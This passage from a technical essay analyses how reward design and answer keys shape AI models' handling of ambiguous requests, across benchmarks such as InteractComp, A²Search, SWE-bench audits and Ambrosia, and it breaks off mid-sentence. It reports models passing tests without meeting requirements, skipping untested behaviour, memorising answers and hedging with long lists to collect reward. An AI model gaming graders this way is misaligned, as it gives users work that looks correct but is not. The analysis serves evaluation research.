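To write a question, annotators found two similar things, one much better known than the other. They described only what the two had in common and made the lesser-known one the target. One question asks for a team sport in which players take turns to hit a projectile at over 100 miles an hour while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, though baseball also seems to fit. The details that set Hornussen apart, such as its plastic puck and the wooden boards the defenders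 use, are in a context given only to the simulated user.

The agent can search the web or ask the simulated user yes-or-no questions. The user answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the hidden context. The instructions forbid asking the user to confirm a complete answer, so the agent can't ask "Do you mean baseball?", though a person would probably ask that first.

Deng, Huang and colleagues also tested each question on three models that had no user to ask. If at least two of them answered correctly, the annotators revised the question to make it more ambiguous. Eight models answering from memory were right between 1.4% and 7.6% of the time. These low scores for guessing are partly a result of how the questions were selected.

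GPT-5 scored 7.6% from memory, 9.5% with search, and 13.7% when it could both search and ask questions, which was the best result among 17 models. When given the hidden context, it scored 67.9%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model in that setting, scored 71.5%. The models could therefore answer many of the questions once they had the missing facts, but they rarely obtained those facts by asking, even though the prompt warned them that their initial understanding was probably incomplete.

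Requiring more questions helped some models. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 scored 20% when it could choose how many questions to ask, and it asked an average of 1.9 even though it had up to 20 rounds. When Deng, Huang and colleagues required at least eight questions, its score doubled to 40%. They interpret this as an ability that the model has but doesn't use. The other models' results support this interpretation less. Whatever the minimum, Claude Sonnet 4 never scored above 18%, and GPT-4o-mini never scored above 6%, which was lower than its best score without a minimum.

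### Newer models on related tests

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested later models on 211 multi-step research questions, each with one to three ambiguous steps. Their simulated user gives a clue instead of a yes or no, because they consider InteractComp's replies too limited to represent real conversation. They also object that some of InteractComp's questions depend more on what the model already knows than on searching. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%.

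Guessing works much better on these questions. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, models that guessed at an ambiguous step without asking were right 56.5% of the time, while models that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time. These figures cover single steps, so they aren't directly comparable with InteractComp's scores for whole questions. The models also chose when to guess, and may have done so at the easier steps. Even so, asking offers a large gain here, although the likely reading is often right.

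In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) apply InteractComp's design to questions about company accounts. Each of their 173 questions has a default reading, which they expect a non-expert to assume, and a different intended reading, which is the target. Five people who saw the questions and the relevant passages from the accounts, but not the hidden context, chose the default reading 66% of the time and the intended one 34%.

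The default and target labels may sometimes be reversed. For "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", the default is $62.87 billion for one segment of the business, and the target is $46.75 billion for the whole company. Many people would assume the question was about the whole company.

Being able to ask the user did not improve the scores of three models on a sample of 50 of these questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% with only a passage from the accounts and 44% when it could also ask. GPT-5.6 fell from 36% to 30%, and Kimi K3 from 38% to 34%. Each passage contains both the default and the intended figures, so a random choice between them would be right half the time.

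Forcing GPT-5 to ask questions didn't help here either. On the full set, it scored 20.2% when it could choose whether to ask and 1.5% when it had to ask four questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to unhelpful questions that used up the limited number of rounds. A required question helps only if the model asks about the right thing and uses the reply in its answer.

### When the obvious answer is never right

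Deng, Huang and colleagues recommend their benchmark for reinforcement learning as well as testing, since a program can easily check its short answers. As a test, it measures whether a model recognizes that an answer other than the obvious one fits. But a model trained only on this benchmark would learn that the obvious answer is always wrong.

Suppose 97 out of 100 people who describe such a sport mean baseball and the other three mean Hornussen. With the shopping game's rewards, answering "baseball" earns 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 on average, asking a question that identifies the sport earns 0.9, and answering "Hornussen" earns −0.94. The best policy is to answer "baseball" without asking.

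If the training set contains only lesser-known targets, "baseball" earns −1 every time, asking earns 0.9, and "Hornussen" earns 1. Training therefore steers the model away from the likely reading and rewards naming the lesser-known candidate without asking most highly. Among ordinary users, an unnecessary question would lower the average reward by 0.04, but habitually choosing the lesser-known candidate would lower it by 1.88.

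A model may learn to ask the user first, because obscure candidates are harder to find than famous ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their financial questions, using example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. After training, it asked the user something on 100% of held-out questions, up from 55%. All of these questions were ambiguous, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also ask about clear ones.

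A training set could avoid this bias by making the popular candidate the target as often as people mean it. *InteractComp*'s questions could then appear alongside similar ones whose answer is baseball. An easier option is to choose targets regardless of how well known they are. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does this with an existing set of 830 search questions. It keeps each question's original answer as the target, reveals only the two weakest clues, and checks that at least one other answer fits them. 699 questions passed. Each request also ends with "I remember a few more details if you need them," which is a much stronger hint to ask than most users would give.

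How the target is chosen matters less when no reading is much more likely than the others. Wang and colleagues tested models on 200 questions from AmbigQA. When the target was the most specific reading, models gave some valid answer 2.1 to 2.3 times as often as they gave the target answer. When the target was chosen at random, the ratio was 2.1.

### Fixed and redrawn targets

A task-maker can fix one target for each request or draw a new one each time the request comes up. If the target is fixed and training repeats the request, the model can memorise the answer. Once it has learned that "that jacket" in a certain dialogue means object 46, it gets a reward of 1 for saying so at once, compared with 0.9 for asking. If the task-maker instead draws the target from two equally likely jackets in each episode, the memorised answer gets an average reward of 0, so asking is still better.

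GRPO can encourage memorisation even before the model knows the answer. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, two ask for clarification and earn 0.9 each, one guesses the right jacket and earns 1, and one guesses the wrong jacket and earns −1. The group's average is 0.45, which puts the lucky guess 0.55 above average and asking 0.45 above, so training reinforces the lucky guess slightly more. If the target is fixed, this happens to the same guess each time the request returns. But if the target is redrawn each time, each jacket is right half the time, so guessing averages 0.45 below the group's mean while asking averages 0.45 above it.

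The real episodes in the shopping game have fixed targets, and even the random picks stay the same from run to run. Memorisation probably had little effect, because each reinforcement learning method went through these episodes only once and the test used different ones. The imitation model also trained on 18,600 synthetic episodes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy made these from real dialogues by shortening the candidate lists and picking new targets from the shortened lists, so the same words could lead to different targets in different episodes.

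On a sample of 100 test episodes that needed at least two questions, the imitation model named the right object in 71% after training on real episodes alone and in 88% after training on both real and synthetic episodes. The new targets may not be the reason for the improvement, since the synthetic episodes also gave the model far more practice with requests that need several questions.

Redrawing the target is easy in the shopping game because SIMMC 2.1 records the properties of every candidate, so the scripted user can answer for any of them. In *InteractComp*, the hidden context describes only the lesser-known target. To make baseball the target in some episodes, someone would have to write a second context for it. Without such additional contexts, training on the 210 questions would always use the same 210 answers.

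The task-maker must also decide how likely each target is when it is redrawn. If all targets are equally likely, the model is never trained on a request with one obvious reading. The shopping dialogues provide little evidence for setting more realistic probabilities, because even when a later turn settles the target, it shows only what one customer meant on one occasion.

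## Answer keys that accept one of several valid answers

Many question-answering datasets record a single answer to each question, and a grader that relies on them marks every other answer wrong, including correct ones. When a question has several correct answers, the recorded one can act as a hidden intent that nobody chose. It is in the answer key only because whoever built the dataset happened to follow one route to an answer, not because of any fact about a user.

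*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in models that search Wikipedia before they answer. In one example from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several linked facts, the question is who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for labels owned by Warner Music Group and by Sony Music Entertainment, but the answer key lists only Warner. The model has no user to ask, and a user couldn't have told it which company the key lists.

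### A valid answer treated as an error

Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO, and divide the difference between each attempt's reward and the group average by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a model attempts the Crowell question eight times, answering Warner in four attempts and Sony in the other four. Warner earns 1 and Sony earns 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each Warner attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each Sony attempt gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. A false answer in Sony's place would also get −1, so training makes Sony less likely just as it would a false answer.

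If two of the Sony attempts had named an unrelated company, they would also have received −1. With a key that accepts both owners, six of the eight attempts would earn 1 and two would earn 0. The valid answers would get about +0.58 each and the wrong ones about −1.73, so training would discourage only the wrong ones.

Training pushes the model hardest towards the recorded answer when the model rarely gives it. If the model answers Sony seven times and Warner, the recorded answer, once, the Warner attempt gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If it answers Sony all eight times, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

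### Finding the missing answers

Zhang and colleagues added valid answers to existing keys in four steps: sampling, filtering, verification and grouping. They started with 49,938 questions from three datasets and had each of five existing search models attempt every question 16 times, for about four million attempts in total.

A language model filtered these by removing the answers that meant the same as the recorded one. Zhang and colleagues also discarded all of a model's attempts at a question if none of the 16 gave the recorded answer, because the model probably couldn't solve it. But good models may never give a recorded answer that is obscure or mistaken, so this rule leaves some of the most misleading keys unchanged. Removing duplicates left 208,829 attempts.

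Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI then checked whether the search results in each attempt supported its answer. Their instructions were to ignore outside knowledge and the attempt's own reasoning. Two of the paper's authors judged 100 of the accepted answers at each threshold to decide how many of the four models had to agree.

| Verifiers that must agree | Attempts kept | Share judged valid by the two authors |
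|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues required support from three verifiers. At these rates, about 18,700 of the attempts they kept had valid answers, compared with about 36,500 of the attempts that at least one verifier supported. The strict threshold keeps most errors out of the key, but it probably also excludes many valid answers, which training continues to penalise.

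In the last step, another model grouped different wordings of the same answer, such as "five" and "5", so that they count as one.

The process found additional answers for 19.0% of all the questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue. It found them for 19.3% of the questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA draws on. AmbigQA's annotators, however, found several answers to more than half of the questions in its development and test sets. The automatic process therefore seems to miss many ambiguities that people find, perhaps because it can only add answers that one of the five search models gave.

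Some of the additions differ from the recorded answer only in their level of detail. For example, the recorded answer to a question about where an Ottoman sultan died is Constantinople, and the added answer is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. To get full credit under a key that includes both, a model would have to list the palace and the city.

### Scoring a list of answers

The reward is based on the F1 score mentioned earlier, which Zhang and colleagues calculate over whole answers. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

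*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A response with at least one correct answer earns 1 − *α*(1 − *F1*), with *α* set to 0.4. A response with no correct answer earns 0.1, and one in the wrong format earns 0. This formula applies to every question, whereas Saparina and Lapata use separate rewards for ambiguous and unambiguous requests. The table shows the results when the key has two valid answers.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
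|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid answer | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.87 |
| Both valid answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both valid answers and a wrong one | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| One valid answer and a wrong one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| One wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Warner and Sony now earn the same reward, so training no longer favours one over the other, but it does favour listing both. If one attempt in eight names both companies and the other seven name one, the list gets a normalised reward of +2.65 and each single answer gets −0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference in reward.

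The same reward can also encourage a model to list several answers when it is unsure which one is right. Suppose a question has only one valid answer, and the model has two candidates and gives the likelier one a probability of *p*. Answering with that candidate alone earns *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) on average. Listing both earns 0.87 for certain, which is better whenever *p* is below about 0.85. The grader can't distinguish this hedging from a list that reflects real ambiguity.

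Lower values of *α* favor hedging more. At 0.2, listing both candidates is better up to a probability of about 0.93, and at 0.8 only up to about 0.70. When Zhang and colleagues tried these values, the model trained with 0.2 soon gave long lists, while the one trained with 0.8 gave close to one answer per question. They chose 0.4 as a compromise. They also compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 attempts and found that larger groups helped, though 32 was only slightly better than 16.

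### Higher scores and longer lists

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained one model, SinSearch, on the same questions with the original single-answer keys, and another, AbgSearch, on AmbigQA's human-written lists of answers. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The first column is the average score on four benchmarks of multi-step questions.

| Model | Multi-step benchmarks, F1 | AmbigQA, F1 | AmbigQA, recall |
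|---|---|---|---|
| SinSearch | 44.4 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| AbgSearch | 31.1 | 47.5 | 43.9 |
| A²Search | 48.4 | 48.1 | 43.2 |

A²Search also beat a model with 32 billion parameters, which averaged 46.2 on the multi-step benchmarks. It did so even though those benchmarks still have single-answer keys, so giving a second valid answer lowers the score. But listing several answers also gives a model more chances to include the recorded one. With three attempts at each question, SinSearch reached a recall of 49.8, close to the 51.2 that A²Search reached with one. A²Search's prompt also allowed up to three answers, while SinSearch's asked for one. The gain therefore can't be credited to the wider key alone.

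Zhang and colleagues rescored the multi-step benchmarks with a language model that judged whether answers had the same meaning. A²Search still led SinSearch by 62.7 to 57.5, so differences in wording don't explain the gain either.

AmbigQA is a better test of whether a model lists the right answers, because people wrote its answer key. A²Search scored 3.5 F1 points higher than SinSearch on AmbigQA without training on any of its data. It still gave only one answer to 77% of the questions, although more than half of them have several.

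On MuSiQue, where the questions are much harder, the same model gave more than one answer 47% of the time. Using their verification process, Zhang and colleagues found valid alternatives for only 19.7% of MuSiQue's test questions. About 7% of the model's responses had more than three answers, despite the limit in the prompt, and the published averages imply that these lists averaged around eleven. The process may have missed some alternatives, but this pattern suggests that the model's multiple answers partly reflect uncertainty.

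### Hidden tests that enforce one reading

In programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests hidden from the model. These tests can accept many programs, but they may enforce a choice that the request left open. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a benchmark built from real software issues, gives an example in which the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

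OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't state, and in 18.8% they checked for features it didn't request. Both shares are probably lower across the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason a model fails.

A model can pass such tests if it has already seen the answer, so they reward memorisation, as a fixed target does in the shopping game. In one problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after recalling in its reasoning that the real software gained that parameter in a later version.

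OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. That figure includes tasks whose tests are too weak as well as tasks whose tests are too strict.

Overly strict tests are less common in some settings. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one coding agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and a second agent tries to repair the code. Two of the paper's authors examined 50 repairs that failed only the hidden test. They found that 45 had missed the bug, three (6%) were legitimate and two were unclear. Two of the legitimate repairs correctly rejected an invalid access token but returned a different error from the one the test expected. The 6% is a share of failed repairs, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's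 figures, which are shares of tasks.

The same fault occurs in training data. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,567 command-line tasks built for training with GRPO. For each generated task, one agent wrote the instructions, the tests and a sample solution. The sample solution could pass even when the tests enforced a convention missing from the instructions, because both relied on the same assumption. Another agent therefore reviewed the tasks that every attempt had failed and discarded 94 as badly designed, around 2% of the total.

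That review doesn't cover tasks where a few attempts happen to follow the convention. These can do more harm, because GRPO then makes the other attempts less likely. In *SETA*, the reward is the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing all of them. An attempt that fails one test out of eight because of an unstated convention scores 0.875, while one that happens to follow the convention and passes all eight scores 1.2. An earlier check for tests that depend on unstated conventions may catch some of these tasks.

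### Weak tests and vague prompts

Making tests stricter can also make them reject valid answers. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for solutions that pass a benchmark's tests without meeting the request. An auditing agent lists what the prompt requires and writes new tests for anything a solution may have missed. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the solution under audit fails it. A second agent then compares the test with the prompt alone and rejects it if it requires something the prompt doesn't.

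Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing solutions from models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 on five benchmarks, and found that 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting these as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

A solution may also fail a new test because the prompt was unclear. If the prompt states the requirement, Yao and colleagues count the failure against the solution and conclude that the official tests were too weak. If the prompt only implies it, they check what the other models did. A model counts as skipping the requirement if most of its solutions that passed the official tests fail the new one. If at most half of the models skip the requirement, they assume a reader could infer it, and the failure still counts. If more than half skip it, they blame the prompt and let the solution keep its pass.

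By this rule, prompts were underspecified for 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, three of 13 tasks in SkillsBench, and both audited tasks in SWE-Marathon.

The rule depends on models reading prompts well. Yao and colleagues point out that a model may understand a requirement and still skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour, and that models may share a misreading. The rule can also fail in the other direction. If six out of ten models happen to share the author's reading of an unclear prompt, the other four are marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation.

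One DeepSWE task shows how a stricter test can reject a valid reading. The task requires a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling log, but doesn't define what the flag means when automatic scrolling is off. It could mean only that the view is at the end of the log, or also that the view will follow new entries. The official tests check the flag's initial value only with automatic scrolling on, where the two meanings agree. The reference solution uses the second meaning, but all 30 solutions that passed use the first, so a new test based on the reference solution would have failed all of them.

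Yao and colleagues also built a version of their audit that uses fewer resources by examining a few solutions and reusing the resulting tests on all the others for the same task. The full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the failures this version found, and the researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified prompts. Neither version is designed to detect official tests that demand too much, because both rely on the assumption that those tests check only what the prompt requires.

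### What a wider key leaves out

Accepting both meanings of the flag would be fair to the 30 solutions. But a program has to use one meaning, whereas a search model can list two companies. A test that accepts either meaning gives the model no reason to find out which one the developer needs, and the wrong choice could break any code that already reads the flag. Yao and colleagues suggest defining the flag in the prompt. This makes the test fair, but it also removes the ambiguity that the model could have learned to ask about.

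The wider key for the Crowell question has the same limit. Naming both Warner and Sony earns full reward, but someone who wants to license the song needs the owner of the label that released that recording. If the model could ask what the person wanted the name for, the answer might show which company to name, but asking would earn no more reward than listing both. To reward asking, the grader would need information about this particular person, which a list of valid answers doesn't contain.

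## Rewarding answers that cover every reading

A grader can reward a model for answering every reading a user might have intended, even without information about the particular user. Saparina and Lapata train a model this way. For the film request mentioned earlier, "Show horror films and thriller films with a budget of 20 million", the model writes up to five readings, each paired with a database query that answers it. Two queries are valid, because the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model gives the user both to choose from, without asking a question.

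### Matching and scoring a list

The model is Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small open-weight model. It is prompted to look for ambiguities, reason about them, and write one pair for a clear request or several for an ambiguous one. The training data contain only the valid answers to each request. These are easier to collect than written readings because they can come from annotators who gave different answers to the same question.

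The model attempts each request 16 times. A program pairs the answers in each attempt one to one with the recorded answers, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. For database requests, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For questions about a text, it depends on how many words the two answers share.

The one-to-one rule stops a single answer from earning credit twice. In a passage about the singer Hilary Duff, "What is his name?" could refer to her husband, Mike Comrie, or her son, Luca. The single answer "Mike Comrie or Luca" has a similarity of 0.67 to the first name and 0.4 to the second, but only the better match counts. If *M* is the total similarity of the matched answers, the two possible rewards are

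recall = *M* / (number of recorded answers)

precision = *M* / (number of listed answers).

The program uses recall when the dataset has several answers to a request and precision when it has one. The combined answer about Duff's family therefore earns 0.67/2 = 0.33, while two separate answers earn 1. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that skips a request if all attempts earn the same reward.

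### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

The table shows the reward for lists of different lengths, assuming that every list of two or more includes all the recorded answers.

| Response | Two recorded answers (recall) | One recorded answer (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| List of two | 1 | 0.5 |
| List of three | 1 | 0.33 |
| List of five | 1 | 0.2 |

For the film request, five queries that include both valid ones earn as much as the two valid ones alone. If the user had asked only for thrillers with that budget, a list of five queries would earn 0.2 instead of 1. The best response therefore depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous, and the model's input doesn't include that label.

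Suppose the model has two candidate answers and assigns probability *q* to the request being labeled ambiguous. Giving one answer yields an average reward of *q*/2 + (1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*/2, and giving both yields *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2. Giving both yields more when *q* is above one half.

The mix of training requests influences *q*. About 12% of the test questions are ambiguous in Abg-CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, and about 30% are ambiguous in Ambrosia, a set of database questions. For training, Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous examples until there are three for each clear one. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should then assume *q* = 0.75 and list both answers, but with the original mix it should give only one.

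Their results without the repeated examples fit this calculation. Full coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which the response contains every recorded answer. On Abg-CoQA it was only 15.5%, compared with 61.0% when the examples were repeated, and on Ambrosia it was 9.2%, compared with 74.1%. Recall on Ambrosia fell to 49.4%, roughly what a model would score by giving one of two valid answers. Precision on the clear questions in Abg-CoQA rose from 40.7% to 82.1%. Choosing the three-to-one ratio therefore also means choosing how readily the model lists several answers.

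The reward also encourages lists of more than two answers. Suppose a third reading has probability *r* of supplying a recorded answer that the list would otherwise miss. On an ambiguous request with two recorded answers, it adds *r*/2 on average, and on a clear request it lowers precision from 1/2 to 1/3. With *q* at 0.75, adding the reading raises the expected reward when *r* is above 0.11. For a fifth reading the threshold is only 0.03, because each extra answer lowers precision by less than the one before.

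Mislabeling an ambiguous question as clear also changes the incentive. If annotators recorded only Warner for the question about the record label's owner, the program would treat the question as clear, and a model that listed Warner and Sony would receive 0.5. *A²Search* avoids the need for this label by using answer-level F1 for every question. Under F1, if a question has two valid answers, a list of five that includes both scores 0.57, less than the 0.67 for one valid answer alone.

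In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give a fixed number of answers, such as three possible diagnoses for a patient, and reward it with a point for each valid one. In one version, the model also states its confidence in each answer and loses reward when that confidence is poorly calibrated, so a doctor might see tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia at 30%. The model gives the same number of answers even when one would do. On the medical questions, the first diagnosis in the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to give a single diagnosis.

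### What the model wrote for the film request

Saparina and Lapata publish their model's full response to the film request. It contains five readings, each with its own query. Two queries return the films with a budget of 20 million that are either horror or thriller. Two return every horror film plus the thrillers with that budget. The fifth returns nothing, because it searches for a single genre entry that is both horror and thriller. The response includes both valid answers, so its recall is 1.

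The written readings are less helpful than the queries. None of them limits the budget to the thrillers. Two of the queries do, because without a pair of brackets the database applies the budget only to the second genre. A user who can't read database code would see four nearly identical descriptions and get different films depending on which they chose. The reward doesn't discourage this, since it depends only on the answers.

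Mismatches between readings and answers seem to be uncommon, though. Saparina and Lapata took 30 ambiguous requests from each dataset and had three people judge whether each stated reading fitted its answer. The judges accepted 90.0% of the pairs from Abg-CoQA and 91.7% of those from Ambrosia, and all three agreed on more than 80% of the pairs. They judged only the fit, so a wrong answer still counted as a success if it matched its reading. Some readings were also worded too vaguely to help, such as "The question is ambiguous."

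The model finds almost as many valid answers when it doesn't write out the possible readings of a request, so the readings mainly help the user choose among the answers. A version trained to list only answers reached full coverage on 61.8% of the ambiguous requests in Abg-CoQA and 71.8% of those in Ambrosia.

### Results on three datasets

Ambrosia comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *AMBROSIA* (2024), and covers three types of ambiguity. The film request is an example of one, in which a phrase can attach to different parts of the sentence. AmbiQT, from *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023), makes the database ambiguous, for example by giving students both an admission number and a roll number when the user wants their "ids". Saparina and Lapata used AmbiQT only to test the model they had trained on Ambrosia.

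The table compares their model with prompting and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the same small model to reproduce the recorded answers. The larger prompted model has 235 billion parameters, and its rows show whichever version had the higher full coverage. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns cover only ambiguous requests.

| Dataset and method | Recall | Precision | Full coverage | Precision on clear requests |
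|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, prompted 4B | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| Abg-CoQA, prompted 235B | 66.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Abg-CoQA, fine-tuned 4B | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 70.6 |
| Abg-CoQA, reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| Ambrosia, prompted 4B | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Ambrosia, prompted 235B | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| Ambrosia, fine-tuned 4B | 72.7 | 75.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
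| Ambrosia, reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| AmbiQT, prompted 4B | 20.5 | 27.2 | 9.3 | – |
| AmbiQT, prompted 235B | 60.5 | 63.2 | 38.2 | – |
| AmbiQT, fine-tuned 4B | 40.6 | 50.8 | 21.9 | – |
| AmbiQT, reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 | – |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest recall and the highest full coverage on all three datasets. But on Ambrosia, fine-tuning on the same answers had already raised full coverage from 3.8% to 66.4%. Much of the improvement over prompting therefore came from seeing examples of what the dataset counts as a valid answer. GPT-5.4, which had no such examples, reached only 16.0% at its highest reasoning effort.

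AmbiQT is a better test of whether the model learned something general. The fine-tuned model did worse on it than the larger prompted model. The model trained with reinforcement learning still had higher coverage than the larger model (49.1% vs. 38.2%), but lower precision.

On the clear questions in Abg-CoQA, the trained model included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but its precision was about the same as before training. One would expect both figures if the model listed two or three answers to questions that have one. Almost nine in ten of the test questions are clear, so a typical user would have to read past answers to questions they hadn't asked.

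Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, found even more excess when they ran the Ambrosia model themselves. It gave five queries per request, whether or not the request was ambiguous, and on average only 2.99 of them returned distinct results. For 76.4% of requests, it produced more results than there were valid answers. This is hard to reconcile with the precision of about 75% that both teams report, unless that score leaves out some of the excess, such as queries that return nothing.

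They also tested the model with only the definitions of the database tables, since a company may not want to send its data to an outside model. Recall fell from 85.4% to 69.1%. This may be partly because some queries use values that the definitions don't include. For example, several queries for the film request refer to horror as genre 1.

A simpler way to get a list of answers is to run an ordinary model several times. Saparina and Lapata tried this with ten attempts per request, and it never produced all the valid answers to an ambiguous request in Ambrosia. The model kept giving answers based on the same reading.

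### The comparison with a model that asks

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to choose between answering and asking a clarifying question. Their method, ACT, starts from recorded conversations that show when the assistant should do each. It pairs each good response with a bad one that makes the other choice, and trains the model to prefer the good one. The model also writes its own responses during training. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers, and the whole exchange becomes a good or bad example depending on the quality of that answer.

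On Abg-CoQA, ACT's final answers averaged 75.1 out of 100 for similarity to the recorded answers, while the listing model's averaged 83.0. Saparina and Lapata conclude that listing readings is more effective than clarifying them over several turns.

The two systems differ in too many other ways for the scores to show that. ACT trained Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model, on 250 conversations. The listing model started from a 2025 model and trained on more than 6,000 questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini Ultra scored 77.5 with just ten examples in its prompt, so a stronger base model could account for part of the gap.

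ACT also rarely asked at the right time on this dataset. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score averaged over asking and answering, and ACT scored 53.3 out of 100. A model that never asked would score about 47, because it would do well on answering and get zero for asking. From their published averages, ACT's F1 for asking alone works out to about 14, so the comparison is with a model that mostly guessed.

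The scoring may favour a list as well. Chen and colleagues ran a separate conversation for each recorded reading so that a lucky guess could satisfy only one reading, but a list can contain the answers to all of them. The similarity score also does not account for the user's effort in reading several answers or replying to a question.

Saparina and Lapata ran a fairer test, using the same small model for both methods. In the asking version, the small model works out the readings and writes one clarifying question. A larger model then generates the possible user replies, and the small model answers each one. Even when the trained model handled all of the small model's steps, full coverage was 55.3% on Abg-CoQA and 63.4% on Ambrosia, compared with 61.0% and 74.1% for the plain list. Some questions addressed the wrong ambiguity, and the larger model sometimes left out a plausible reply.

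This still doesn't settle whether listing is better, because the model had been trained to list readings but not to ask questions. Before any training, asking first did better on Ambrosia, with a recall of 36.3% against 22.5% for listing. A real user would also know which reading they meant, so nobody would have to think of every possible reply. The most useful result may be that the trained model's readings improved the clarifying questions. When the untrained model both asked and answered the questions, using those readings raised full coverage on Ambrosia from 8.4% to 59.5%.

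### Where a list helps and where it fails

Listing works well when the readings are few and the answers short, as with the names of Duff's husband and son. It also helps when the user doesn't know enough to answer a clarifying question. In one conversation from Abg-CoQA, someone learns that Bohemia once ruled Silesia and then asks what other state ruled it. To get the Holy Roman Empire as the answer, they would have to specify the 14th century, which they couldn't do without having read the passage. Given a list of answers, they only have to recognise the one they were looking for.

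A program can also use the list by running each database query, discarding any that duplicate another's results, and carrying the rest forward separately. Yin and colleagues built a system that does the first two steps. It looks for competing readings, keeps those whose results differ, and shows the user what each would return. For a request about $150 wellness programs and day spas, one reading returns two results and the other returns six. On Ambrosia, the system kept an average of 1.76 readings per request. Its recall was slightly lower than the listing model's with the full database and higher with only the table definitions, but its main version uses a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

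The number of readings can quickly exceed what a model can list. According to *ARCS* (2026), a newer benchmark for database questions, earlier sets such as Ambrosia and AmbiQT have at most one point of ambiguity per question, with two or three readings. A request with three independent points of ambiguity and two readings of each has eight combinations, more than the listing model's limit of five. Three short questions would be enough to identify the right combination. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA have more than five readings, and one has 41.

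Covering every reading works poorly for long tasks, even when there are only two readings. An agent that spends an hour researching a report would need about two hours to cover both, and the user would discard one of the reports. *IntentRL*, a method that shares its name with Saparina and Lapata's model, trains research agents to clarify what the user wants before starting.

Some actions also rule each other out. The film queries only read the database, so running both does no harm. If the user had asked to delete horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, running both would delete every horror film, including any the user wanted to keep. Here the list is useful only before the model acts, when the model can offer it as options in a question. Saparina and Lapata think this is probably the best format in practice, with room for the user to reply freely if none of the options fits.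 They haven't tested which format people prefer, and their reward can't teach a model to use the reply, because no user takes part in the training episodes.

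## One request, several simulated users

To learn to use replies, a model needs someone to reply, and whoever replies has one reading of the request in mind. Zhang, Knox and Choi, who first posted their work in October 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, deal with this by simulating several users for the same request. Each user has a different hidden intent, so the request has several right answers, one for each conversation. A response does well if many of the users get the answer they wanted.

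### From conversations to preference labels

The method produces preference labels, which mark one of two responses to a request as the better one. A program creates one simulated user for each recorded answer to the request. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer, and the program compares them as follows:

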